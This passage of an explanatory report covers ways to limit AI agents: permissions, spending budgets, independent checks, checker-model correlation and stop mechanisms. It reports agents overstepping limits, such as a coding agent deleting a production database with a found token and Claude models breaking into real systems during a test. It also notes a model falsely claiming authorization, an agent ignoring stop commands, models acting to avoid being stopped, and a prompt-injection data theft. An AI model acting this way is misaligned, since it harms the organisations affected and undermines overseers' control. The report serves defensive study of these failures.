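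Excess permissions predate AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 study by Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub jobs had more permissions than they needed. These figures describe the permissions that accounts and programs held, while *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), by Kaiyue Yang and colleagues, examines which tools AI agents chose. Six of the 11 models they tested picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of 544 simulated tasks.

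### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The heise online article *AI agent deletes data* reports that the agent was working in a test environment when a credential did not match, and that it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in an unrelated place.

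PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. Its founder, Jer Crane, is quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* as saying that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, according to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise. Railway later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

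When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, confirms that the agent used a locally stored token to delete a production volume.

Several ordinary limits would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. A token that worked only for domains could not have deleted the data. Backups kept elsewhere would have survived. Railway already delayed deletions customers made through its website, but not those made through the API, which the agent used. Its staff say in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that both routes now have a two-day grace period. A rate limit would not have helped, because the agent sent only one deletion request.

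Narrow credentials do not prevent every loss, because an agent allowed to rewrite a file can usually ruin it as well. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that erased a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Such work needs backups that the agent cannot reach.

### Least privilege and dangerous combinations

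*Least privilege* is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions needed for its current task. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

One way to limit an agent's permissions is to issue a new credential for each task and let it expire. GitHub, for example, can issue app tokens that last an hour and are restricted to specific repositories and permissions. The expiry limits how long a misled agent or a thief can use the token, but it does little to prevent a deletion that takes a second, so the restrictions on what the token can do matter more.

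Some permissions are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. In October 2025 Meta published the Agents Rule of Two, which Parkinson and colleagues build on. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these:

- input from sources that may be hostile
- access to sensitive data
- a way to change things or communicate with the outside

The GitHub attack needed all three: a malicious issue, access to private code and a place to publish it. The theft would have failed if any one had been missing. The rule is less useful against mistakes. No attacker was involved at PocketOS, where the agent's power to change things was enough to cause the damage.

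### Elastic least privilege

The permissions an agent needs often change partway through a job. It may have to read code to diagnose a fault, then edit the code to fix it. Granting broad permission in advance gives the agent more authority than it needs at first, but frequent requests for more permission can wear people down. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

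Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent uses a budget to borrow extra permissions. The system is still a design, and its numbers are illustrative. The agent always holds a small *baseline* of permissions, which uses none of the budget. The agent's owner sets an outer limit on what it may borrow. A *ceiling* rules out certain actions altogether, such as deleting a repository, and any combination that breaks the Rule of Two.

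A separate program, the issuer, hands out the credentials and charges for them by the minute:

*cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)*

- *w* is the power of each borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the fraction of the combination already present. With one of the three Rule of Two properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the last one at any price.
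- *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The increase fades with time.

Because *s* multiplies the whole sum, a step toward the ceiling increases the amount that every permission the agent has already borrowed adds to the total. The properties also stay with the session after the agent returns a permission, since the agent may still retain what it read.

The budget works like a token bucket, holding up to 600 units and refilling at 5 units a minute. Borrowed permissions last at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing, and end sooner if the budget runs out or the agent returns them early. When the time or budget runs out, the issuer withdraws the credentials, so the agent doesn't need to cooperate.

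In the worked example, the agent has to repair a public program that no longer builds. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so the session starts with one risky property and *s* is 1.5.

1. At minute 40 the agent borrows permission to read the code. This costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units over six minutes.
2. At minute 46 it borrows permission to write. Writing to a public repository is a way to communicate with the outside, so *s* rises to 3. As this is a second request, *h* is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22. The cost becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
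3. At minute 52 it finishes and returns both permissions, after spending another 84 units.

The total is 93 units. Borrowing both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have brought the total to 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240. About two-thirds of the reduction comes from returning them after 12 minutes, and the rest from waiting to borrow the more powerful one.

In the same simulation, a malicious issue contains instructions to collect private code, and the agent starts borrowing access to one more private repository each minute. By the eighth, it is using 49 units of the budget a minute, and the budget cannot support a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. But an agent can copy a repository in seconds, so the budget only limits how much it can read. The theft fails because the ceiling blocks every attempt to publish.

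These protections work only if every credential the agent can reach comes from the issuer. The PocketOS agent used a credential it had found in a file. A company would first have to remove such leftover credentials, and finding them all may be harder than building the issuer.

### Whether agents respond to the price

The design would work better if agents tried to save their budget. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version on eight models, using Yang's 544 tasks. Each task offered three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones. Every ordinary tool failed the first time with a temporary error and worked on the second try.

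Labels showing each tool's power halved the share of runs in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, from 38% to 19%. But the model mostly tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, and the share of runs it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 19% to 22%. When the researchers also told it to prefer minimal permissions and retry after errors, that share reached 51%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39% of runs.

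Agents seem to use powerful tools mainly after errors. Two smaller Qwen models used one in 6 to 8% of runs without errors, compared with 70 to 88% when the ordinary tools failed at first. The PocketOS agent also used a stronger credential after an error. Newer models may behave better than the ones in this test, but labels cannot replace limits on an agent's permissions, because the agent can ignore a label.

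### Spending caps

A *spending cap* can apply to each transaction, each period or each payee. Suppose an agent buys office supplies and may spend $100 per order, $200 per day and $150 per day with any one seller. The order cap limits the loss from a single mistake, and the daily cap limits the total loss from repeated ones. The payee cap keeps one dishonest seller from taking the whole day's allowance.

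A spending cap works only if the system checks it before committing the money. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days. Their owners learned of it from a $47,000 bill for AI model use. Microsoft, describing its cost-control software TokenOps, points out that a monthly cap can fail in the same way if the system adds up the spending only afterwards.

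Reserving the money first avoids this:

1. The agent proposes a purchase with a maximum price.
2. A ledger outside the agent sets that amount aside, or refuses if the balance is too low.
3. After the payment, the ledger records the real price and releases the difference. If the purchase fails, it releases the whole amount.

Suppose two agents share a $500 balance and each tries to spend $300 at the same moment. If both only check the balance, both payments go through, for a total of $600. With reservations, the first request sets aside $300, leaving $200, and the ledger rejects the second.

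The cost of a call to an AI model is harder to reserve, because nobody knows it until the call ends. TokenOps therefore checks whether the most expensive possible outcome would fit in the remaining budget. Without such a check, a single call can exceed the budget. In a test by Ye and Tan, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) had used 56,000 by the time their software stopped it.

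Limits on the number of steps or calls also stop loops, but they control cost only roughly, because one action can be very expensive. An agent that can spend money also needs a cap on the cost of each action. That cap can't replace the limit on number, because it does little when the problem is the number of actions, as it was with Knight Capital's share orders.

An agent should not be responsible for tracking its own use of resources. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate how much more they would need partway through a task. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On tasks they went on to fail, they still usually predicted success after using 60% of their eventual total.

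### Signed payment mandates

If an agent holds a card number, any cap lower than the card's own limit depends on the software around the agent. A *payment mandate* attaches the cap to the payment instead. The user digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission expires, and the payment system can reject a charge that does not match. The agent cannot raise the amount without invalidating the signature.

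Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is built on such mandates. One kind covers a specific basket that the user has seen and approved. Another lets the agent make purchases while the user is away, under conditions the user set in advance. The second kind is more convenient but leaves more room for error. For example, a mandate for "running shoes under $120" would also permit a bad pair from an unreliable shop. The signature helps to settle disputes by proving what the user allowed, but it doesn't prevent a bad purchase.

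No cap will prevent every loss. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal for handling the losses that remain. An agent's provider would post collateral before handling a customer's funds, and an insurer could promise to reimburse losses in return for a premium. This would compensate the customer but not prevent the mistake. The researchers who proposed the standard acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the difficult part.

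### Why caps must add up

If twenty agents may each spend $200 a day, their owner could lose up to $4,000 a day, or $120,000 over 30 days. Someone who checks the agents one at a time sees only a daily limit of $200 for each.

Agents often run the same model and read the same information, so they can go wrong together, which makes the total matter more. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) examined recordings of agents that met the same planted instruction while doing different jobs. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action. This is a common-cause failure, like several angle-of-attack vanes freezing in the same climb.

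Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated a company whose purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in total. A price alert then prompted every agent to try to buy at once. Each order was within the $50,000 cap, but with 50 agents the company exceeded its $250,000 limit in all 300 runs.

| Agents | Loss with individual caps | Loss with one shared budget |
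|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | about half the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | about half the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit | about half the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit | about half the limit |

Stopping all purchases once observed losses reached the limit worked less well. When losses were detected late, the company still lost 2.2 times its limit because the agents had already committed the money.

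When agents share a budget, their spending must be counted together. Microsoft's engineers found that two agents on one job were each keeping a separate count against the same $2 cap, so together they could have spent $4. Every test had passed without catching the problem. The engineers fixed it by moving the count into one ledger.

The same applies when an agent hands work to other agents, since it could otherwise escape its cap by creating helpers. Ye and Tan require the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the original budget minus a reserve, typically 10 to 15%. An agent with $100 might keep $10 and give three helpers $30 each. Anything unspent returns to the pool. In elastic least privilege, helpers also inherit the session's risky properties, so an agent cannot get around the Rule of Two by giving the forbidden step to a helper.

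An attacker can also split one large payment into many small ones. In the simulation, individual caps let a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer through in pieces. The shared budget stopped it at $459,000, however small the pieces were, because it counted the amount paid instead of the number of payments. Limiting each agent to a twentieth of the budget reduced the loss to $200,000.

Like the slow orders from the share-buying program, small payments can also add up without breaking a daily cap. An agent that wastes its full $200 daily limit costs $73,000 over a year, unless a monthly cap below $6,000 stops it sooner.

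### Limits on what cannot be undone

The amount an agent spends is often a poor measure of the harm it does. A spending cap would not have stopped the request that deleted PocketOS's database, because the request cost nothing, and it would not stop an agent from publishing private code, which is also free.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget therefore charges for the loss that would remain after refunds and repairs. In their simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but sometimes much less. To be cautious, the ledger charges 52%, a loss that only one purchase in 20 exceeds. A typical $15,000 purchase then uses up:

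0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800

The $250,000 budget covers 32 such purchases. Their real losses average 25%, or $3,750 each, for a total of $120,000. This is why the shared budget in the table ends up at about half the limit.

The prices are the method's weak point, and the simulation makes the method look better by supplying correct ones. When the ledger charged half the right amount, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. The figure was 77% when colluding agents could pass off final payments as refundable, so separate, trusted software has to classify each action. Even the cautious 52% charge failed in 59% of runs when the event that triggered the buying also cut the average recovery from 75% of a purchase's value to 25%. It is better to charge too much than too little, because people notice when useful purchases are blocked and can correct the charge.

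Lost data, outages and legal trouble are hard to express in dollars, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that they may need separate budgets. Many of these budgets could be simple counts. An owner might allow an agent to delete ten test files a day, write to five new outside addresses and delete no production data. Such limits are crude, but an owner can set them without estimating what a lost database is worth.

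### The cost to useful work

A tight limit blocks good actions along with bad ones. In the purchasing simulation, all the routine orders before the price alert went through, but only 14% of the orders in the rush that followed did. Some of the blocked orders may have been sensible. Once the rush had used up the budget, ordinary orders had to wait for it to refill. An attacker could drain the budget to stop everyone else's work. Giving each team of agents its own share of the budget helps. When one team misbehaved, this raised the percentage of another team's orders that went through from 48% to 89%.

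Evidence on how caps affect the quality of work is mixed. Ye and Tan had agents write and revise code for 70 problems. Capping usage and the number of revisions cut usage by 90%, while the success rate fell from 60% to 53%. The drop was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop. Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run by 79% and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. However, a run can finish within the cap and still give a wrong answer.

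The Rule of Two also blocks some legitimate jobs. An agent that moves part of a private program into a public repository may need all three properties. The owner then has to approve an exception, or have a trusted program clean the material before a new session publishes it.

If the same exception keeps coming up, the limit is probably in the wrong place. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner regularly review the permissions the agent has borrowed, consider adding those it often needs to the baseline, and remove those it no longer uses. Owners can easily neglect the removals because nobody complains about having a permission they don't need. Without removals, a series of reasonable additions could give the agent as much access as the broad GitHub token.

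## Checking an AI agent's decisions before it acts

Permissions and caps limit the damage from a wrong decision but don't improve the decision itself. An aircraft computer can compare two sensors before it acts. An AI agent works from text, including its instructions, the files it opens and the replies it gets from other software, and any of these can contain false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases that began with a false statement in the instructions.

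### A false statement and the evidence against it

Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models in exercises that an outside partner had built. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake let the models reach the real internet. In seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each, four models broke into real organizations' systems.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic later took the replies the model had received and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as pointing to real systems in only three places, or about 1% of its actions.

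As on Lion Air 610, a second reading was available, but nothing independent compared it with the first. Unlike a stuck vane, which gives the same wrong reading all flight, this model interpreted the evidence less accurately as the run went on. Researchers paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers said they might. Fewer than 200 actions later, about 15% did.

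The false statement is only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September the company had changed its mind, partly because of replays in which it added stronger signs that the internet was real. At one decision point, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without the stronger signs and about 88% with them, but it went ahead about as often in both.

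Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, identified it as real, and assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorized it, it always answered that it had no authorization.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Even the newer models' rates are far too high to rely on a model's own judgment of whether a target is real.

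### Checking against a record the agent cannot change

A list of permitted targets would have prevented all four break-ins if software outside the model had enforced it. The instructions contained no such list. Adding one to the instructions would help less, because the model can stop following it. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the step, it stopped only 40% of the time.

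The same kind of check works for ordinary business. Suppose an agent reads an emailed invoice for $8,000 and prepares to pay it. Before the money moves, a simple program could do the following:

1. Look up the supplier in the company's register and compare the bank account number with the one on the invoice.
2. Look up the purchase order and compare the amount.
3. Read the balance from the bank, not from the agent's notes.
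4. If anything differs or is missing, hold the payment and ask a person, who calls the supplier on the number in the register.

A program comparing two copies of an account number needs no tolerance for small differences, because the copies should match exactly, unlike the readings of two angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ, the program can't determine which copy is wrong, but holding the payment for a day is usually safe.

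The record has to be independent of the agent. If the agent can edit the supplier register, it may "correct" the account number there using the same fraudulent email, and the check will then pass. The program also has to look up the exact target instead of accepting the agent's best guess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a user of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked it to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Checking who owned the job would have shown whether it was the right one.

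Some checks examine the state of an action's target. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's automatic checker now looks up whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. It also checks what unsaved work could be lost before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

A record can also be wrong. In the consumer-credit business that Guda and colleagues describe, agents may apply only the approved version of a policy currently in force, and if the software finds no such version, the case goes to a person. But new policies needed human sign-off before they entered the record, and the delay left an old one in place. The agents kept demanding extra identity checks from customers who no longer needed them. The agents' decisions passed every check against the record, and an internal audit eventually found the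 problem. Someone therefore has to check the record against its source from time to time.

Records are a good way to check whether an account number is right or a policy is current. They are little help in judging whether a purchase is sensible or an email is wise, so companies usually ask a person.

### Asking a person every time

Claude Code used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The action waited for an answer, so the user, unlike the Lion Air crew, didn't have to race the automation. Users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic warned that people stop paying close attention to them. By August 2026, the approval rate was 97%.

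An approval rate alone can't show whether users review an agent's commands carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. A 93% approval rate is consistent with either careless users or careful users of an agent that is usually right. To tell them apart, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see who notices.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced an approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI model used as an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

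People refused only six commands that the checker had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone.

The study probably understates how well people review commands at work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, while an engineer might look harder at a command that could erase a database they are responsible for. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

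In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

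### Asking only above a threshold

If human attention is limited, it makes sense to save it for the decisions that matter. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose "bounded action authority", a rule for agents that deal with customers. The agent may act alone if the consequence of the action, such as the size of a refund, does not exceed a fixed ceiling. Anything larger goes to a person for approval. A second ceiling limits the total over a rolling period. An agent that exceeds it must stop acting alone until someone has reviewed what happened.

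The rule does not depend on how confident the agent is. This is sensible because an agent can be confident and wrong, as Mythos 5 was about its simulation. Aldridge and Krawciw also want people outside the team that built the agent to set the ceiling, with a lower ceiling for an agent that acts directly than for one that only drafts actions.

They don't say how high the ceiling should be, but a simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *r* be the cost of one review, *e* the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches and *v* the loss from a wrong action. A review is worth its cost if:

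*e* × *q* × *v* > *r*, which means *v* > *r* / (*e* × *q*)

Suppose a review costs $2 of staff time and one action in 100 is wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, review is worth its cost for actions above roughly $220. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early on, which would raise that threshold to nearly $1,200, and 5% after 50 prompts, which would raise it to $4,000. A company that lowers its ceiling for unreviewed actions to be safer sends more prompts to the same people, and may end up with less protection for the large actions.

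There is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of the individual commands. But users may reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, so this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one. Nobody has tested the finance proposal in use, and people could still answer prompts carelessly even if they rarely saw them.

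The other difficulty is measuring an action's consequences. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot promised a customer. Like the deletion at PocketOS, such a promise costs nothing at the time, so a spending cap would miss it. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest scoring these actions on a severity scale. As with the budget for irreversible losses, someone other than the agent should do the scoring.

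### Asking a second model

A second AI model can check every action without getting tired, and for much less than a person would cost. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

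In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

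Kohli converts the correlation, *φ*, into a number of independent votes. For *k* models:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

Two models are then worth about 1.4 votes, three about 1.7 and nine about 2.2. The total never passes 2.6, however many models are added. These figures are approximate because, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula is exact for averaged errors only if every judge's errors vary equally.

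The correlation was even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas correlations among people are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent votes, while three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5.

For an agent, the important number is how often a dangerous action gets past every check. If each checker misses a fraction *p* of dangerous actions, two of them miss the same one with probability:

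*p² + φ × p × (1 − p)*

The second term weakens the protection gained from using several models, just as a shared cause weakens the protection gained from using several angle-of-attack vanes. The table uses *p* = 10% and Kohli's correlation. The correlated figures for three models also assume a beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to describe votes that tend to agree.

| Action goes ahead if | Missed, errors unrelated | Missed, correlation 0.39 |
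|---|---|---|
| The only checker approves | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two approve | 1% | 4.5% |
| At least two of three approve | 2.8% | about 8% |
| All three approve | 0.1% | about 2.7% |

A majority vote among three models is barely better than one model. Letting any of the three block the action works better but causes more false alarms. Anthropic's checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so three like it would wrongly block at most 1.2%, which seems acceptable where a mistake would be serious.

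None of these studies measured models approving an agent's actions, so the correlation in that setting could be higher or lower. People disagreed on some of the sentence pairs, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Newer models may be wrong less often, but the result from Kim and colleagues gives no reason to expect the errors that remain to be more independent.

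Giving the checker different information may help more than choosing a different model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews an agent's records after it acts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly said that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not. Claude Code's checker, which reviews actions before they happen and never sees the agent's reasoning, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's.

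Hiding the reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss problems. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system and later wrote that the company was real. The monitor flagged that statement but none of the actions, and Claude Code's checker would have blocked only 7% of the actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have flagged all three of the incidents that Anthropic tested, though Anthropic already knew about these cases.

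## Stopping an AI agent that is already acting

If every check misses a bad decision, someone has to stop the agent while it is working. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had to do this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Yue had connected it to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that appears in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Yue ran to the desktop computer hosting the agent, a Mac mini, and stopped the agent there.

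The story is based on Yue's own account, and it is unclear how many emails were deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the loss of a large part of the inbox.

Yue blamed *context compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. Yue said the instruction to ask first was lost this way. That would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after the stop messages, which came later.

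### Asking an agent to stop

A stop message in a chat is usually handled like any other instruction. The software has to pass it to the model, and may do so only after the current batch of actions finishes. The model then has to put it ahead of the task. If either step fails, the agent keeps acting.

Ending the program on the Mac mini did not depend on either step. Perez points out that closing the program that carries out the model's requests, revoking its credential or cutting its connection works regardless of what the model writes. In tests, some models have acted to avoid being stopped, so stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation.

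A chat message asking the agent to stop is still useful as a first attempt, because it lets the agent finish a half-written file. But a stop button in a phone app should signal the program that carries out the agent's actions, not the model. If the agent is still acting ten seconds after the signal, separate software can end the program and revoke the agent's access, much as a timer cuts the power to a machine that has failed to brake.

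### What a stop has to reach

The Mac mini was a convenient place to stop the agent because the program that acted on the inbox ran there. Many agents are more spread out. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop:

- A *simple* stop is a single control that anyone nearby can use, such as an escalator button.
- A *sequenced* stop follows a set order, as in a chemical plant.
- A *networked* stop, as on a railway, affects other traffic. A passenger may see the danger first, but the driver and controllers have to coordinate the response.
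- A *distributed* stop, which AI agents need, involves several companies that each control only part of the system.

The model's provider can stop it from answering, but the agent's program may still carry out instructions it already has. The business using the agent can cut off a tool, but the program may try another. A cloud company can shut down the server, but a person or an automated system may restart the program elsewhere. Even cutting the power does not reverse a payment already made, and it may corrupt the logs of what happened.

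An invented example shows how much can continue. A manufacturer's purchasing agent misreads a price alert and starts buying the wrong part in orders of $5,000. An employee notices at 10 a.m. and halts the model, but nothing else:

| What remains | Cost by the next morning | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight orders the supplier has received | $40,000 | Canceling them with the supplier |
| Six approved orders in the program's queue | $30,000 | Stopping the program or revoking its permission to order |
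| A helper agent running on another company's model | $10,000 | Revoking the helper's credential |
| A scheduled job that repeats a fixed order every night | $20,000 | Deleting the job |

The company ends up with $100,000 of unwanted parts, $60,000 of it ordered after the model stopped.

Revoking the agent's credential would block the queue, but it could also lock the company out of the account it needs for cancellations. A better procedure takes the steps in order:

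1. Withdraw permission to place orders from the agent and its helpers. Keep a separate staff account that can cancel them.
2. Pause the queue and the scheduled jobs.
3. Cancel the orders already sent, starting with those closest to shipping.
4. Copy the logs, the queue and the agent's instructions to storage the agent cannot change.
5. Shut down the program and the helpers.
6. Check the supplier's own list of open orders instead of relying on the agent's report.

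If the supplier has already shipped two orders, the company is left with $10,000 of unwanted parts. It has still reached a reasonable safe state, because no new orders can go out, someone is dealing with the remaining ones, and the records survive.

This works only if the company knows which helpers and scheduled jobs exist. If all credentials come from one issuer, as in elastic least privilege, the company can at least find all the credentials the agents hold and revoke them together.

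An agent's credentials can also expire unless a supervising program keeps renewing them, much as a safety valve closes when it loses compressed air. A forgotten helper agent would lose its access within minutes, though a fault in the renewal system would stop every agent at once. Perez describes proposals to build a similar mechanism into AI chips, which would stop working without regular authorization.

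Perez also suggests delaying actions that are hard to reverse. Suppose the purchasing agent placed its eight orders evenly between 9 and 10 a.m., and the program held each one for half an hour. Only four would have reached the supplier by the time the employee noticed.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out how often AI systems are stopped, Perez studied 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each report separately. Perez settled some disagreements personally and the rest with rules fixed in advance. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system.

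Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 stops. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, including the grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs inside the system accounted for only 32 stops.

The 80% figure is not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI, because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. A car crash that was over in seconds counts as "no stop" whatever the company did next. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it may not include stops that prevented harm.

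In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Either nobody had the legal authority to use or require an existing means of stopping the system, or the technology itself did not exist:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
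| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Part of the contrast between physical and other harms comes from how Perez defined the categories. Under the coding rules, a gap counted as legal when AI-generated content such as deepfakes spread through online platforms. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Counting those 249 as technical gaps would cut the overall legal share from 80% to 41%.

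The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly harder cases, and changed the coding of five. As with other pairs of AI models, agreement did not guarantee correct coding.

The study provides even less evidence about agents that act on accounts. Of the 35 autonomous systems with no means of stopping, 30 lacked the technology, which supports building it in. But 23 of those 30 were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents.

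### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop something. The proportion is a little misleading, because 13 of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots. But only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and Vietnam's AI law. California's AI Transparency Act, one of the other four, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license if the customer removes the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

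Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. An agent that buys office supplies would probably not count as high-risk. A company using a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but public authorities have no power to press the stop button themselves. They can order a recall and may allow up to 15 working days for it.

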